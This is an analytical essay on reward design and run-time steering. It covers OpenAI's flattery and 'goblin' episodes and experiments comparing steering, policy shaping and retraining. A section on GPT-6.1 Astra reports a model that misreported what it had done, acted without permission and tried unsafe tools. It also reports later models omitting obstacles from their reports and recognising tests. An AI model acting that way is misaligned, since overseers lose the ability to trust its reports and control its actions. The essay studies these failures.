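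This is probably the best-known case of an added reward going wrong in a widely used product, but the evidence that the reward was to blame is incomplete. OpenAI knows far more about the training than any outsider, and it had little reason to blame its own decisions without cause. But its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, or with one trained with that signal and none of the other changes. The account therefore supports the claim that an added reward can help upset a balance that was working, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

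### How the goblins spread

The flattery was obvious within days, but OpenAI needed months to explain why its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI first clearly noticed this in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for specific verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

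The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that most goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers, on average.

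The instructions alone could have explained that, so the investigators looked at the rewards. They took answers to the same task from the reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without, and compared how each reward signal had scored them. The reward for sounding Nerdy stood out, giving higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Nobody had meant to reward these words, but they tended to appear with a style that OpenAI did reward. The covariance argument describes this situation, in which a trait spreads because it is more common in answers that score well.

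That did not explain why other personalities mentioned goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% of other answers. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from the Nerdy training, which is unsurprising because every personality uses the same network weights.

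The habit could also pass from one model to the next, even to a model with entirely new weights, because developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training. Once goblins had become more common in those answers, they also became more common in the examples, and a model trained on the examples would produce still more. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 turned up many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

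In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, the company's programming tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction to Codex to suppress them, which changed what the model wrote but did not remove the habit from its weights. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references.

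The goblin investigation gives better evidence about causes than the account of GPT-4o. It compared answers to the same task, which rules out the explanation that some tasks call for more goblins, and it found that the Nerdy reward was consistently more favourable to them than the other signals. However, OpenAI does not report training a model without that reward for comparison. The reward favoured the creatures in 76.2% of datasets, but this figure does not measure how strongly it favoured them. In the other datasets, something else may have had an effect.

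Some of the later evidence is also ambiguous. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality. But if that personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, withdrawing it would cut them by about that much without any change to the model itself. GPT-5.5 is more informative, because it never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. That fits OpenAI's explanation that the tendency spread through training data, although the two models also differed in other ways.

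The model's frequent mentions of goblins were unusually easy to investigate because anyone can count a word, and a company loses little by admitting to them. Flattery is harder to measure, and developers may be less willing to publish cases that did serious harm. Like Krakovna and colleagues' collection, published cases therefore can't show how often added rewards cause trouble in practice.

### The model OpenAI did not release

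In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had expected to launch in October. The decision followed internal tests that found the model worse than its predecessor in two respects. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

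The predecessor had seemed to be an advance on this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the model went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Good behaviour on this test evidently did not guarantee that the next update would stay within its limits.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other ways. It could finish more demanding work without help, and it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to avoid tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. Choosing the size of the flower-bed penalty involves a similar trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra became less lazy and more likely to overstep its limits in the same update, but that does not prove that training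 against laziness caused the overstepping.

Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision without giving a new release date. The company said it would concentrate on making future models safer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The order of the releases does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from further training of the shelved model or from an earlier starting point. Further training would suggest that developers can repair such faults without starting again from an earlier point.

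The new model may still have the fault to some degree. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people want, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted when they refuse.

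The same report says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developers could retrain it, see its scores improve and still not know whether it will behave differently in use.

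## Experiments that compare reward changes, retraining and lighter interventions

Steering means changing a policy's actions at run time while its weights stay fixed, as OpenAI did with its written instruction about goblins. Papers that propose steering usually start from the premise that retraining is slow, expensive or harmful. A few also include tests of a retrained agent alongside the steered one, so readers can check the premise against the results.

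### Two routes through a grid

The simplest comparison uses the two-route grid of Poupart and colleagues. Steering raised the share of trips by the upper route from 43% to 82%, and continued training raised it to 86%. The results varied enough between runs that this four-point difference may be due to chance. The average trip lengthened slightly in both cases, from 4.36 steps to 4.54 with steering and 4.59 with continued training.

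The steering method works on the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers recorded 20 trips by the unchanged policy and scored each successful trip +1 for the upper route or −1 for the lower one. For every action, they calculated which small change to the activations h would make that action more likely. They weighted each of these directions by how far the return G was above the average b, and then took the mean:

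v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. At run time, the program replaces h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero restores the original policy.

A single choice shows why this works. Suppose the probability of going up at the fork is the logistic function of u·h, where u is a fixed set of weights, and starts at 0.43. The average score is then 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14. A trip by the upper route contributes 1.14 × 0.57u to the average vector v, and a trip by the lower route contributes (−0.86) × (−0.43u). Both are positive multiples of u, and weighting them by how often each route is taken gives v = 0.49u. Adding v to the activations makes going up more likely.

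Three older steering methods left the share of upper-route trips between 41% and 49%. These methods compare activations on upper-route trips with activations on lower-route trips. But this policy's only input is the agent's current square, so its activations at the fork are the same on every trip. They differ only once the agent is on one of the routes, when the differences reflect the choice it has already made.

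This experiment gives little support to the idea that retraining is slow. Continued training needed three updates on the same 20 trips, while steering needed one. Poupart and colleagues counted the updates and the numbers stored, but they did not report training times or test whether continued training damaged other skills. Their continued training was reversible, because they stored the change in the weights separately and could apply it at any strength.

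### Chess tactics and football passes

In chess, the researchers started with a network trained to predict the moves of players rated around 1500. They used 40 puzzles for each of three tactics and limited every method to the same KL divergence from the original policy. When applied to one tactic at a time, steering and continued training each made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely, on a geometric average. When the changes for all three tactics were active together, both methods made it about 2.2 times as likely. Steering needed 1,152 stored numbers for the three tactics, while continued training needed 663,552, even though the training changed only six of the network's layers.

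Combining all three tactics may have had a larger effect partly because it changed the policy more. The KL divergence was about 0.7 for the combination, compared with a target of 0.1 for each tactic alone. The best method also differed between networks that imitated weaker players and those that imitated stronger ones. The test measured puzzle moves, so it does not show whether any of the networks played better chess.

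In a football simulation, the researchers tried to increase passing by a team that relied on pressing its opponents. The team originally completed 6 passes per match. Steering raised this to 29.8, while continued training left it at 4.8. Low-rank adaptation, which also trains weights, raised it to 32. Training weights can therefore produce the change, and ordinary continued training might have done so too with a looser limit on how far the policy could move.

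Steering was also unreliable. When the researchers tried to increase passing by a team that already passed along the wings, its completed passes fell from 70 to 28 per match. In another test on the pressing team, the result depended on the discount factor used to build the steering vector. The team completed 29.8 passes with a factor of 0.25 and 8.4 with 0.9, compared with 7.4 without steering.

The strength α needs a value as well. Poupart and colleagues give a formula that calculates it from a chosen KL divergence ε:

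α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

F measures how sensitive the policy's choices are to changes in the activations. With the formula, the designer doesn't have to guess α but must still choose ε. The approximation behind the formula holds only for small changes.

### Advice about rewards and advice about actions

In their survey of human advice, Najar and Chetouani distinguish between turning a person's feedback into reward and using it to change the policy directly, which researchers call policy shaping. Suppose a trainer says "good" whenever the delivery robot steps towards the door. Turning each "good" into a reward could create the same loop as the progress bonus. Policy shaping would only make the approved step more likely in that position, so there would be no extra reward for the robot to collect.

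Rewards have an advantage over direct advice because they also affect earlier choices. A penalty for entering the flower bed can teach the robot to choose the long route at the gate. Advice against entering changes only what the robot does at the edge of the bed, when it is already on the short route and its policy may not provide a useful next action.

### Points and violations in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared policy shaping during training with policy shaping at run time in ten text-based adventure games. The games came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection in which people have labelled choices that involve harms such as deception and killing. The original agents used a form of Q-learning and were trained only to score points.

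One set of agents trained with an ethical penalty. The program subtracted it from the estimated return of an action whenever a classifier, a network trained to recognise harm, flagged that action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the classifier flags a as harmful

This penalty changes the estimates that guide the agent's choices during training, while the game's reward stays the same. It is therefore policy shaping, although it resembles a penalty in the reward.

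The run-time method leaves the original agent as it is and mixes its action probabilities with probabilities from a different classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and sneak past with probability 0.1, while the classifier assigns those actions 0.05 and 0.95. The chance of killing the guard falls to 0.475 at α = 0.5, but only to 0.73 at α = 0.2.

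The table shows points as a percentage of those available. Violations are scaled so that an agent that chooses at random scores 100. Each run-time agent targeted one kind of harm. The total for violations is an average over these agents, and the deception figures come from the agents that targeted deception.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
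| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with ethical penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that run-time shaping produces more ethical behaviour than the penalty during training. This holds at high values of α, but the agents then score far fewer points. At α = 0.2, run-time shaping had the same total violations as the penalty and scored about 8 points less. Comparing totals is somewhat unfair to run-time shaping, because each run-time agent targeted only one kind of harm while the penalty covered several. Run-time shaping did reduce deception more than the penalty did, so it may suit a designer who cares about one specific harm and can accept a lower score.

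The agent loses points because, at α = 0.2, the classifier in effect makes each choice with probability 0.2, and it has no information about how to win the game. If a quest requires five particular choices in a row and the classifier would always choose differently, the agent completes the sequence at most 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. At α = 1, the classifier makes every choice and the agent scores no more points than one that chooses at random.

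Adding run-time shaping at α = 0.2 to the agents trained with the penalty brought little extra benefit. Total violations fell from 106 to 104, but points fell from 27.7 to 18.3.

### Side effects and false alarms

Steering against one harm also changed others. Killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, so a designer who measured only killing could miss an increase in deception. The researchers suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one, so an agent that avoids killing a guard may lie to him instead.

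The same method can also make an agent more deceptive. Reversing the classifier's preference raised deception by the penalty-trained agents from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8, higher than in the agents trained only for points. The researchers present this flexibility as useful because a designer may want to undo a mistaken restriction, but it also lets anyone who controls the run-time settings remove a restriction that was right.

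The classifiers raised many false alarms. The one for killing detected 94% of the killings in the test games but, judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. Killings are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces many more false alarms than correct warnings. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed harm worse than excessive caution, but false alarms can steer an agent away from harmless ways of scoring points.

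The study describes retraining as slow and resource-intensive, but the only figure it gives is "several hours" for each agent and game. At that rate, retraining for ten games would take a few days on a single machine, which is inconvenient but feasible. The alternative also required training, with a separate classifier for each kind of harm. Those classifiers worked in games outside their training data, so the time saved would grow with the number of agents. The study did not compare the total time and computing that the two approaches required.

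### Fairness without retraining

Other researchers tested run-time shaping for fairness, which depends on what has happened over a whole episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, took agents trained to maximise a total reward and tried to make them share it more evenly between several goals. Their measure of fairness sorts the returns for the goals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the greatest weight:

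φ(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with w₁ > w₂ > …

The fairest action therefore depends on the rewards so far. Suppose an agent has collected 10 apples and 2 melons and can pick one more of either. A melon gives a score of 3w₁ + 10w₂, and an apple gives 2w₁ + 11w₂, so the melon is better by w₁ − w₂. If the agent stood on the same square with 2 apples and 10 melons, the apple would be better.

The method adds a second network that estimates how much each action will improve fairness, based on the agent's situation and its rewards so far. The researchers trained this network on recorded behaviour of the original agent, with some random actions mixed in. At run time, the program multiplies each action's probability by e^(λ × fairness estimate), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

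They compared this with agents trained from the start to maximise fairness. The table shows results for PPO, A2C and DQN (a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network) in a game with four crops.

| Algorithm | Measure | Original agent | Run-time shaping | Trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Total reward | 700 | 804 | 483 |
| PPO | Reward from the worst crop | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52 |
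| A2C | Total reward | 600 | 695 | 614 |
| A2C | Reward from the worst crop | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | Total reward | 530 | 639 | 619 |
| DQN | Reward from the worst crop | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Only PPO trained for fairness gave the neglected crop a substantial share, and it earned much less in total. Training the other two algorithms for fairness barely helped the worst-off crop, so a designer can't assume that retraining will produce the intended change. Run-time shaping spread the reward a little more evenly but still left one crop almost untouched.

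Siddique and colleagues emphasise that run-time shaping also raised total reward. This was probably because the original agents, though trained to maximise that total, had stopped well short of the best policy. If they had reached it, the same shaping could not have increased the total and might have reduced it.

Run-time shaping did better in a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where it produced more equal populations than training for fairness and kept the smaller population larger. The original agents' behaviour may explain part of the difference. An agent that almost never harvests a crop provides little experience to learn harvesting from, whereas both animal populations are always present in the otter simulation.

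The λ needed to change the delivery robot's behaviour would depend on how often its original policy takes the long route. Suppose it does so on 1% of trips, and the second network gives that route the higher score. With two actions, the program rescales the network's scores to +1 and −1, so raising the long route's share to 50% requires e^(2λ) = 99, or λ = 2.3. If the robot takes the long route on only 1 trip in 10,000, λ has to be 4.6. Because the program rescales the scores at every step, a high λ also greatly raises the odds of the higher-scoring action in situations where the choice hardly matters.

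Siddique and colleagues write that retraining is often impractical because of the computation, time and data it requires, and they cite Mujtaba and colleagues for this. The only figure Mujtaba and colleagues give is several hours. The comparisons don't include the computing time for training a fair agent or the time for training the second network.

### Changing the reward and retraining together

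Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, combined the two standard remedies, reward shaping and retraining. They labelled a trained agent's actions as good or bad in context and used the labels to train a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests. They then retrained the agent, reducing its reward whenever the tree flagged an action.

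The experiments used a program that controls how fast a computer sends data, a set of traffic lights and the game Snake. The unwanted actions were slowing down on a clear network, giving a green light to empty lanes while others were jammed, and turning away from an apple for no reason.

| Task | Fall in unwanted actions | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data | about 60% | rose in some cases | up to 38% |
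| Traffic lights | about 89% | rose | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | about 93% | fell by about 1.5% | about 1% |

The researchers also trained agents without the penalty, so the improvement was not just the result of another round of training. This is one of the few studies here that measured training time, but it reported only the extra time for using the tree, not the time for retraining or for finding the right penalty. The researchers trained 80 agents across the three tasks, including 45 for the data-sending task, with five at each of nine penalty strengths.

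Carmel and Katz say that their method helps when people can recognise bad behaviour but can't define it. Their tests did not cover that situation, because they chose the labels using rules they had written. For the data-sending task, one rule required recent ratios of data sent to data received to be below 1.2, and the tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. This shows that the tree can recover a simple rule from examples, but not that it can find one nobody knew. Carmel and Katz also did not report whether the retrained agents had developed other bad behaviours.

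In the data and traffic tasks, removing the unwanted actions could raise the reward because those actions also interfered with the original goal. Crossing the flower bed, however, gets the parcel to the door sooner. The researchers' method of applying the penalty would not work there either. They multiplied positive rewards by a number below 1, such as 0.1, and divided negative rewards by it, but the delivery robot's reward for entering the flower bed is 0, so it would not change. The designer would have to subtract a penalty instead, and choose its size.
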